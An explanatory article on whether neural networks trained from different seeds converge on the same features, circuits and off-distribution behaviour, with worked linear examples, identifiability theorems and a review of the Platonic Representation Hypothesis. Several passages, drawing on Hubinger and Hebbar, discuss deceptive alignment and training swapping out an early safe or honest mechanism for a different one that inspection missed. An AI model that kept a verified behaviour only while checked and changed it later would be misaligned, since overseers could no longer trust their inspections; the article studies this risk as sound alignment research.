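# Do separately trained neural networks converge on the same solution, and does the convergence hold off-distribution?

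## The claim that trained networks converge, and what it would rule out

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers start from random weights, then repeatedly run the network on a batch of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This whole process is called a training run. A single number, the seed, determines the run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce networks with different weights. Their accuracy is usually much the same, which raises the question of whether they also work the same way inside.

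Whether separately trained networks converge matters in practice because a network can replace one internal way of producing its answers with another during training. If the new way gives the same answers on the training data, the training scores won't reveal the change, yet the network may answer differently on other kinds of input. Separately trained networks often end up looking alike inside, which is one reason to think such replacements are not arbitrary.

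"Separately trained" can mean several things. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a paper on the stability of training, distinguishes between noise (from batches, random alterations of the examples, and small irregularities in the arithmetic of graphics processors), the network's current state, and the training procedure. Researchers cannot always vary all of these. Someone fine-tuning a network (training a finished network further on a narrower task) can change the settings of the procedure but not the initial weights. A study that varies only the random seed is a narrower test of convergence than one that also varies the data or the network's design.

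### Features, circuits and mechanisms

Networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every input, and the activations in a layer make up the layer's representation of that input. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a function that assigns one number to each input. In the networks they studied, features are directions in a layer's representation, meaning weighted sums of neurons, and often a feature is a single neuron. Their standard example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

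A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The curve detectors get most of their input from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Positive weights link detectors of similar orientation, and negative weights link detectors of opposite orientation, so a detector fires when many short pieces line up along one curve. The team checked this explanation by setting all the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the artificial version behaved much like the original.

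A network's mechanism is the internal computation that turns an input into an output, and it may involve one circuit or many. Two different mechanisms can agree on every training example. In an example from Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a classifier is trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. A rule based on color and a rule based on shape both classify every training example correctly, but they give opposite answers when the colors are swapped. The swapped inputs are off-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. Hubinger reports that networks consistently learn the color rule.

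A commenter, TurnTrout, questioned what causes such preferences. He argued that image classifiers tend to rely on texture because engineers train them on small random crops, which preserve an object's texture but not its shape. With more natural crops, networks reliably learn shape. Hubinger answered that the data and the inductive biases of training (its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well) are both essential. Under either explanation, networks trained the same way can agree with one another, and a seemingly minor change in training can make them all agree on something else.

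### Universality, weak and strong

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. They named the one about convergence "universality": "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to anatomy. Different species of animals have similar organs, and networks with different designs and training data seem to form the same parts. He found it more remarkable that circuits recur than that features do.

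In 2020, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also found high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, in the same four. A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual photographs of objects. The team suspected that the hypothesis was true but did not know whether these low-level features were typical.

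They also explained why earlier findings of highly correlated neurons in different networks did not establish universality. A detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body will respond to many of the same photographs, but they are different features, and only the fur detector would respond to a fur coat on a hanger. To establish universality, researchers would have to characterize several features, show that these features and not merely correlated ones form in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

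How much of the claim must be true depends on what it is used for. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features and apply it to every model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one by one. Olah and colleagues also allowed for possibilities between these two.

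Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, named two positions on this range. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that common principles govern the solutions, but each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In their experiments, small networks trained to multiply the elements of mathematical groups consistently used one algorithm, but the components that implemented it, their number, and the order in which the networks learned them varied with the random seed. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, state both forms as formal hypotheses and find evidence only for the weak one.

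The question is still open. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) disputes an earlier finding that networks learn unrelated circuits for modular addition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites several studies in which representations are similar across seeds, widths and architectures, and become more similar as models get larger and better. This trend is behind the idea of a shared "Platonic" representation. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that train the same language model on the same data get the same internal parts. It warns against treating a circuit found in one model of disease data as a definitive account of the disease before anyone has found that circuit under several initializations.

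### The argument from convergence

Applied to reorganization, the reassuring argument has four steps.

1. Training runs that differ in their seeds arrive at similar solutions.
2. The seed therefore does not determine the solution. What the runs share determines it: the data, the task and the architecture.
3. A network that reorganizes partway through training has that same data, task and architecture, so the reorganization should end in that same solution.
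4. Networks with similar internals behave similarly off-distribution, so the reorganized network's behavior there should hold no surprises.

Agreement across seeds is weaker evidence than it looks that data, task and architecture determine the solution, because seeds sample only the starting points that random initialization tends to produce. A commenter on a forum post about training dynamics described training a small network, 500 neurons wide, on toy data with and without a penalty on large weights. The two settings gave different decision boundaries, the lines at which the network's answer changes. When he applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps, he got another boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed. He concluded that practically every seed might lead to one end state while a simple nudge leads to a different one. Another participant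 accepted the possibility but would not count it against convergence, since nobody applies the nudge in ordinary training. The nudge still matters to someone worried about a deliberate or accidental change in the training setup.

Extending the claim from separate runs to a reorganization within one run also requires assuming that training continues until the common solution appears. A run can stop earlier, leaving the network in a state that more training would have replaced. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compares late and steady learners by keeping data, architecture and regularization fixed and changing only the scale of the initial weights. Small scales lead to steady learning, while large ones lead to grokking, in which a network learns to handle new examples long after it has fitted the training set. The paper's subtitle gives the result as "Same Features, Different Encodings", which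 supports a common solution at the level of features but not encodings.

The step from similar internals to similar off-distribution behavior matters most in practice, and the earlier steps do not establish it. Researchers compare internals by running networks on inputs often drawn from the training distribution, where the fur detector and the dog detector look alike. Two networks may also share nearly everything but differ in one small component that matters only on unusual inputs. Whether similar internals lead to similar behavior off-distribution has to be tested for each kind of network.

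### Three conclusions that convergence might support

People who invoke convergence against the worry about reorganization can have any of three conclusions in mind.

- No swap happens. The network keeps the mechanism it acquired early and refines it.
- A swap has a predictable result. The network may replace its mechanism, but other runs show which mechanism will take its place.
- Off-distribution behavior survives the swap. Whatever changes inside, the network gives the same answers as before on unfamiliar inputs.

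If every run on the colored shapes first learns the shape rule and later replaces it with the color rule, the result of the swap is predictable, but behavior on color-swapped objects still reverses. A tester who examined the network at the halfway point would have certified the wrong rule. A swap can also be harmless. A network that changes from repeated addition to long multiplication has a new mechanism, but if it carries out both without error, its answers stay the same for every pair of numbers.

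If separately trained networks end up similar, that is evidence that the result of training is predictable. It doesn't show that each network kept one mechanism throughout training, since they may all have made the same switch from one mechanism to another.

### Path dependence

Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar approach the same problem by looking at training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, they define path dependence as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on the details of its training run. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can cause large changes in how the final model generalizes, including off-distribution. The circuits that form early differ between runs, persist to the end of training and influence what the model learns later. When path dependence is low, runs produce similar models regardless of the order of learning, and new circuits often replace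 older, clumsier ones late in training.

Low and high path dependence each have an advantage and a drawback for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If path dependence is low, two laboratories with slightly different procedures should get models with similar properties, and one run is a good guide to the next. But because training would reach the same final solution by many routes, a property the model has halfway through may not last. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a training history in which a component associated with safe behavior forms early and looks stable until a later component destroys it near the end of training. If path dependence is high, laboratories might have to copy each other's procedures very exactly to get similar models, but the results of an early inspection would stay valid and an early correction would last.

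In one of their hypothetical cases, researchers can confirm that a question-answering model answers honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. Beyond that level, they have to rely on the honest structure persisting as the model improves. There is a fair chance that it will under high path dependence, but under low path dependence the circuits they checked may no longer exist by the end of training.

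So on this account, swaps are common under the same condition that makes their results predictable. Hebbar and Hubinger do not claim to have shown that the two go together. They distinguish consistency over time (how well the mid-training model predicts the final one) from consistency between runs (how well one finished model predicts another), and they leave open whether more of one means less of the other.

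They also stayed mostly agnostic about whether training has high or low path dependence. In his 2022 talk, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence. He cited grokking as evidence for it and, as evidence against it, fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that generalize differently despite identical training data. RobertKirk, commenting on the joint post, doubted that one answer could hold for all training processes, and Hubinger agreed. RobertKirk also pointed out that a single clear difference between two runs is enough to show path dependence, whereas showing its absence requires establishing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. He knew of no training process for which anyone had conclusively done so.

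### Four levels of agreement

Separately trained networks almost never have identical weights, so, as RobertKirk noted, any equivalence between them has to be at a higher level of abstraction. Researchers can look for it at four such levels.

| Level | Two networks agree when | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Features | they encode the same properties of the input | how the features are arranged, and how the network uses them |
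| Geometry | inputs that lie close together in one representation lie close together in the other | which computation produced the arrangement, and what later layers do with it |
| Algorithm | they go through the same steps from input to output | which features carry out the steps, and whether other circuits take over on unusual inputs |
| Input-output behavior | they give the same answers | the reasons for the answers, and the answers to inputs nobody has tried |

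Networks that agree at one level may still differ at the next. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied shared an algorithm but used different features to carry it out. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint that tested no model larger than a language model of 70 million weights, describes networks trained from two seeds that learn the same features, but in directions that match only after a rotation. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between inputs, so a measure of geometry that ignores rotations would count the two representations as the same. But a direction copied from one network into the other would be wrong unless it was corrected for the rotation.

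Comparing two networks' outputs on unfamiliar inputs is the only direct test of whether replacing one with the other would preserve off-distribution behavior. Agreement in features, geometry or algorithm is indirect evidence, and its strength depends on how often it has accompanied agreement in behavior.

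## A two-weight model solved by hand, and what can be proved in general

We can test the argument from convergence by hand on a model with two weights. The model takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example, x2 equals x1 and the correct answer is 2·x1. The prediction is then (w1 + w2)·x1, so any weights that add up to 2 fit the training data perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). This is a simple case of what researchers call underspecification.

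### Two starting points

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, shifts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Because x1 and x2 are always equal in training, a change in w1 has the same effect as a change in w2, so each step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves toward 2, while their difference, w1 − w2, never changes.

This determines where a run ends. A run that starts at (0, 0) has a difference of 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (1, −1) has a difference of 2 and ends at (2, 0). Both have zero training error. The input (1, −1) is unlike any training example. The prediction for it is w1 − w2, the one quantity that training did not change, so the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 2.

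The models agree on some unfamiliar inputs. On (100, 100) both predict 200, even if the training numbers were all below 10. Their predictions differ by x1 − x2, so they disagree only on inputs that break the pattern in the training data.

If the initial weights are random, the seed sets their difference and therefore the model's answer on (1, −1). If they are also all very close to zero, every seed gives an answer close to 0. Those runs converge on nearly the same answer because they all started with small weights.

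### A swap caused by weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Suppose we add a little of it to the second run, which has reached (2, 0). Whenever the sum of the weights falls below 2, the training error pushes it back up. The training error doesn't depend on the difference between the weights, so the difference keeps shrinking. The weights move along the line w1 + w2 = 2 until they reach about (1, 1).

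With a step size (learning rate) of 0.1, a decay strength of 0.01, and training inputs whose average square is 1, for example, each step multiplies the difference by 0.999. The prediction on (1, −1) falls from 2 to 1 in about 700 steps and to 0.02 in about 4,600. The sum settles at 1.99 within a few dozen steps, because decay keeps it slightly below the value that fits the data exactly, and the mean squared error on the training data never exceeds 0.0001.

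Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this time scale for linear models more generally. Along directions in which the training predictions do not change, only weight decay moves the weights. When decay is weak, this drift takes on the order of (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate, λ is the decay strength and β is the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. With the numbers above and no momentum, that is 1,000 steps, after which the difference has fallen to about 37% of its starting value.

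This drift changes how the model computes its answer. At (2, 0) the model doubles the first number and ignores the second, while at (1, 1) it adds the two. Its output on the input (1, −1) therefore goes from 2 to 0, though the training error barely changes. The end point is predictable because weight decay erases the differences between starting points, so every run ends at the same weights.

### Whether the common solution is the right one

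The training data do not show whether the swap improved the model. If the true rule was 2·x1, the model answered (1, −1) correctly before the swap and incorrectly after it. If the true rule was x1 + x2, the swap corrected a mistake.

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, used almost the same model to illustrate the favorable case. He started the weights at (−1, 1) and trained the model on a single example, in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. The weights reached about (0, 2) and then drifted to about (1, 1). He tested the model on 100 random pairs of numbers, with x1 + x2 as the correct answer. Training error was very low after 10 steps, but test error took a few hundred steps to get that low, which is a small-scale example of grokking. If he had used 2·x2 as the correct answer, the test error would have been close to zero after those first steps and would then have risen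 by about as much as it fell in his experiment.

Even the pull toward (1, 1) depends on the units the engineer chooses. Suppose she records x2 in units half as large, so that every value of x2 doubles. The data contain the same information, but the smallest weights that fit them are now 0.4 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The input that used to be (1, −1) is now (1, −2), and the model predicts 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2 for it. With weight decay, every seed would end up near −1.2 on this input, instead of near 0 as in the old units, so agreement among seeds cannot show which answer is correct.

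### Directions that the data leave open

In linear models of any size, the training data determine the weights only in directions in which the inputs vary. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, every gradient is a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. It finds the weights closest to its starting point among those that fit the data.

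Initialization, regularization (weight decay and similar penalties) and the training algorithm together determine the weights along the remaining directions. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that changing the algorithm, or even just its settings, can change the solution. In the two-weight model, if w1 learns three times as fast as w2, a run from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5) and predicts 1 on the input (1, −1).

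*To Grok Grokking* (2026) studies linear regression with weight decay, known as ridge regression. When the decay is small, the model first reaches the solution it would have found without decay. Much later, it approaches the smallest weights that fit the data, the same weights that training from zero without decay would reach.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, extend the two-phase picture to neural networks in general. As the decay strength λ approaches zero, a run first follows the path it would have taken without decay, until it reaches one of many weight settings that minimize the training error. After a time on the order of 1/λ, it starts drifting among those settings toward smaller weights. The theorem requires a smooth loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and a run that would settle at finite weights without decay. This excludes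 classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because their weights would keep growing. Boursier and his coauthors stress that the theorem does not by itself imply improvement on test data.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that separate runs reach the same solution. In the two-weight model, the set of perfect fits is a straight line with a single point closest to zero. In a nonlinear network, the set can be curved, with several points that are each closer to zero than the points around them, or it can consist of separate pieces. Each run drifts within the piece it reached first, so two runs with the same data and decay may end at different solutions.

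### When equal outputs force equal representations

The two-weight model has no internal layers, so it can't show whether networks with the same outputs also have the same representations. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that they do, up to a linear transformation, for a large family of models that includes standard image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. Each of these models turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, its last representation before the output, and has a vector g(y) for every possible output y, such as a class label or the next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

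The proof takes a few lines. For any two outputs a and b,

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

If two models give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both, so the right sides are equal too. Each pair of outputs therefore gives one linear equation connecting the first model's f(x) with the second's f′(x). M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) give enough equations to solve for one representation in terms of the other. The solution is f′(x) = A·f(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

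The theorem's diversity condition requires M independent differences in each model. A classifier with K classes can meet it only if K is at least M + 1. Language models usually have many more classes than this minimum. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its vectors have far fewer entries.

The guarantee covers inputs with positive probability in the data, provided the two models' outputs are exactly equal on them. Suppose the two-weight models are used as two-class classifiers, with the single number w1·x1 + w2·x2 as the representation. On the training inputs, the two representations are identical, so A is 1. On (1, −1), one representation is 0 and the other is 2, and no invertible A turns 2 into 0. The theorem holds for these classifiers on every training input but does not apply to (1, −1).

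Roeder and his coauthors used canonical correlation to test how closely real training approaches the ideal. This measure finds the linear transformations that make two representations as similar as possible, and it equals 1 for a perfect match. In networks trained on patches of small photographs, the correlation rose with the amount of data, the length of training and the width of the network. They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layer, the only one the theorem covers, was much more alike across the models than three earlier layers were.

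### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Separately trained networks hardly ever have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that the guarantee can fail completely when the outputs are only nearly equal. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and larger the more those probabilities differ.

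The proof constructs two models. In the first, the label vectors all have the same length and point in different directions, and each input's vector is closest to the vector of its correct label. The second model shuffles the labels among these directions and moves each input along with its label. Both models favor the correct label, but labels that were neighbors in one may be far apart in the other. As the label vectors get longer, both models become almost certain of the correct label and their outputs become nearly identical, but their input representations remain as different as before.

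In a simulation of this construction, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

A milder version occurred in ordinary training. The team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the representations to two numbers so that they could plot them. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had similar test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their outputs were not nearly equal either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two numbers are also very few for ten classes. In separate experiments on synthetic data, wider networks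 had more similar representations.

The KL divergence gives little weight to labels that both models rate as very unlikely, so it can miss differences between the models on those labels. Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter distance, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and labels, and proved that closeness by this measure limits how different the representations can be. Their CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the bound to constrain their representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a similar result for differences in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. It also reports that a student network trained to match a teacher's probabilities by KL divergence can reproduce the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a simple linear readout could find in the teacher.

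All of these distances average over the data distribution or compare chosen inputs, so they do not limit how much two networks can disagree on other kinds of input. The construction suggests how such disagreement could arise. One network might place an unfamiliar object between its truck and ship clusters, while the other places it between its truck and horse clusters.

### Linear networks in which function and representation come apart

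Networks have even more freedom beyond the last layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W1 to produce the hidden representation, and the second multiplies that by W2 to produce the output. Doubling W1 and halving W2 changes the representation but not the output. More generally, the second layer can compensate for any invertible change to the first.

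Braun and colleagues distinguished four kinds of solution by what each keeps small. The table's last column, which follows from their formulas, gives the output along unobserved directions. These are directions in which no training input has any component, such as (1, −1) in the two-weight model.

| Solution | What it keeps small | Geometry of the hidden representation on training inputs | Output along unobserved directions |
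|---|---|---|---|
| General | nothing beyond the training error | almost arbitrary | arbitrary |
| Least-squares | the combined map from input to output | almost arbitrary | zero |
| Minimum representation norm | the hidden activations and the second layer's weights | fixed by the data | arbitrary |
| Minimum weight norm | the weights of both layers | fixed by the data | zero |

Two minimum-representation-norm networks have hidden representations with identical geometry on every training input, yet each can give any answer on (1, −1). Least-squares networks all give the same answer on every possible input, though their hidden representations may have entirely different geometry. Braun and his coauthors illustrated this freedom by choosing weights that arranged the hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's output.

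They also asked what might push networks toward a geometry fixed by the data. Resistance to noise in the weights fixes the geometry because it favors minimum-representation-norm solutions. Those solutions also leave the output in unobserved directions free, so this pressure could make networks' hidden representations similar without making the networks agree off-distribution. Resistance to noise in the inputs favors least-squares solutions, which leave the geometry free. Good performance on a second, unseen dataset doesn't fix the geometry either, because a network can adjust its output in the unobserved directions and keep almost any hidden representation.

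The exact results hold only for linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear one. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same labels on the whole training set.

This analysis describes which solutions exist. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) examines which ones training finds, for deep linear networks embedded in a larger model. It shows that two such networks trained by gradient descent on small random batches learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if their depths, widths and training data differ. Most optimal solutions do not match in this way, so the agreement comes from the training process.

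Their proof also points to at least six ways the agreement can break. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, shows that weight decay makes the representations differ. In the two-weight model, weight decay instead brought together the outputs of runs on the same data. Whether weight decay promotes convergence therefore depends on what the runs share and whether we compare their outputs or their representations.

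### When learning prefers a simpler, less accurate solution

So far the competing solutions have fitted the training data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which learning favors the solution that fits worse. The argument comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. It concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights (the prior) and updates these probabilities as data come in.

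After n examples, the probability of the region around a solution depends mainly on the cost

n·L + C·log n,

where L is the solution's average loss per example and C measures its complexity. A lower cost means a higher probability. C is low when many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss higher by ΔL and a complexity lower by ΔC. Bayesian inference then favors the simple solution as long as n/log n is less than ΔC/ΔL. Beyond that point, it favors the accurate one. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 5, for example, the change comes at about 4,200 examples.

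Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, observed a transition of this kind in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network saw a few input-output pairs produced by a linear rule and had to predict the next output. When the training data contained an intermediate number of different rules, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule. With longer training, they specialized in the rules they had been trained on, a solution that has no particular reason to work on new rules. The researchers estimated that the specialized solution was more complex than the general one, as the theory predicts.

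Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. Applying the formula to a training run requires assuming that more training steps act like more examples. The transformer experiments support that assumption in one setting.

If the assumption holds more widely, a shared preference for simplicity could make separate runs converge, as Huh and colleagues propose in their simplicity bias hypothesis, but the solution they share could be the wrong one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise this concern about AI alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that fits most of the training data may be much simpler than the intended behavior. Training could settle on the rule of thumb even if only the intended behavior fits the data perfectly. Every seed might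 settle on the same rule, and more training might later replace it in every run.

In the two-weight model, neither term of the formula distinguishes (1, 1) from (2, 0), because all perfect fits have the same loss and the same complexity. Their relative probability therefore depends only on the prior. Under a prior in which the two weights are independent and normally distributed around zero, (1, 1) is the most probable perfect fit. More data reduce the uncertainty about the sum of the weights but provide no information about their difference, so the answer on (1, −1) remains exactly as uncertain as it was before training.

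## Vision and language models: the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its retests

The theorems about representations apply to networks that share their outputs or meet strict conditions on their design and training. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim, that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either would arrive at a model of the world that produced them.

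The hypothesis claims that all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, and that this shared representation reflects the statistics of the world. Earlier researchers called the first claim the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike. Agreement between networks alone supports only the first claim, because similar training data or similar designs could also produce it.

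Huh and colleagues compared trained models and found that better ones have more similar representations. If the same trend holds within a single training run, a network should move toward the common representation as it improves. The hypothesis therefore concerns which representation a network would reach by reorganizing, and doesn't address whether it will reorganize.

### Stitching, CKA and shared neighbors

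Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the first k layers of network f, add a small adapter h, and continue with the later layers of network g:

F(x) = g_m(… g_(k+1)(h(f_k(… f_1(x) …))) …).

Researchers train only the adapter, which multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible up to that simple transformation. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Lenc and Vedaldi, who stitched a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, to one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Other researchers later joined the front of a text model trained in English to the back of one trained in French without training an adapter, by describing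 each input through its similarities to other inputs.

Two other measures need no training, only the two networks' representations of the same n inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average vector from each network's representations. For every pair of inputs i and j, it then takes the dot product of their vectors, which gives one table of similarities, K, for the first network and another, L, for the second. The score is

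CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs. It equals 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. Rotating a representation doesn't change the dot products, so CKA ignores rotations.

The mutual nearest-neighbor score uses only the closest inputs. For each input i, let N_X(i) be the k inputs closest to it in the first representation and N_Y(i) the k closest in the second. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

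mutual nearest-neighbor score = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then chose the neighbor score, arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This choice calls for some caution because they made it after seeing the CKA results. However, when they compared vision models, most of the measures they tried ranked the pairs of models similarly.

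### What unrelated representations would score

Interpreting a raw neighbor score requires knowing the score expected from two unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this expected score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbors and n inputs, because each of an input's k neighbors in one representation has that chance of being among its k neighbors in the other. With 10 neighbors and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 10/999, or about 0.01.

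CKA has a much higher chance level when representations are wide, meaning that their vectors have many entries. It can also be written as ‖C‖² / (‖S_X‖·‖S_Y‖), where C is the table of covariances between the entries of the two representations, S_X and S_Y are the covariance tables within each, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. Suppose two unrelated representations each consist of d independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. The d² entries of C would be zero with unlimited data, but with n inputs each has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). For d = 1,000 and n = 1,001, these expected squares add up to 1,000. ‖S_X‖² and ‖S_Y‖² each have an expected value of d + d(d + 1)/(n − 1), or 2,001. The two unrelated representations therefore score about 1,000/2,001, or 0.5.

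The chance level in this example is about d/(n + d). With 100 numbers per representation instead of 1,000, it would be about 0.09. Real representations are not independent normal numbers, so researchers have to estimate the chance level for each pair of models.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of photographs of places, by each image's 10 nearest neighbors. The models included 17 vision transformers of various sizes and 60 smaller networks, each with a different combination of design and training dataset. Many of those datasets consisted of synthetic images. The last network was untrained, with random weights.

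The team measured each model's competence on the 19 classification tasks in the VTAB benchmark. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representation and left the model unchanged. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78 models. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another and from the strong ones.

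The models in this comparison differ in much more than their random seed, which makes the agreement among strong models more impressive but the cause harder to identify. The weaker models learned from many unusual datasets, so their differences may come from those datasets as well as from their lack of competence.

### Images and their captions

To compare a language model with a vision model, Huh and colleagues gave the vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language model their captions. The neighbor score measured how often images that were neighbors in the vision model had captions that were neighbors in the language model. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

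The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, all released in 2022 or 2023. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP, a vision model trained on images and their captions, matched them most closely, but less so after fine-tuning on ImageNet classification.

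The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbors. Two unrelated representations would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. The result is strong evidence that vision and language models have something in common, but not that they are interchangeable.

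Part of the gap probably arises because short captions leave out information that the images contain. In another experiment, the team used a language model to shorten detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and longer descriptions gave higher alignment.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. They have different implications for inputs outside the training data.

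According to the multitask scaling hypothesis, models trained on more tasks have fewer possible solutions, because each additional task or example rules out some representations. Huh and colleagues also expect the remaining solutions to generalize better, because larger datasets capture more of the structure of the world. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect models to agree on inputs that resemble something in the training tasks, but no reason to expect agreement on inputs that no task constrains. In the two-weight model, a single training example at (1, −1) would determine the answer that the other examples leave open.

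Under the capacity hypothesis, larger models are more likely to find the best representation for their training objective, if one exists. Two small models may learn different approximations of it, while two large ones both reach it. But the objective measures performance on the training distribution. If several solutions are equally good there, extra capacity does not determine which one a model learns, and the solutions may differ on other inputs.

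Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest in their simplicity bias hypothesis that this tendency becomes stronger as networks grow. Of the three causes, only this one selects among solutions that fit the training data equally well, so it gives the most direct reason to expect networks to agree on unfamiliar inputs. They may still agree on a wrong answer, as weight decay in the two-weight model illustrates.

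The experiments do not separate these causes. Stronger models tend to be larger and to have seen more data, so all three hypotheses predict much the same trend.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. It concerns contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the best representation f satisfies

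f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together. The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive for observations that occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so a network trained on either learns the same table of similarities.

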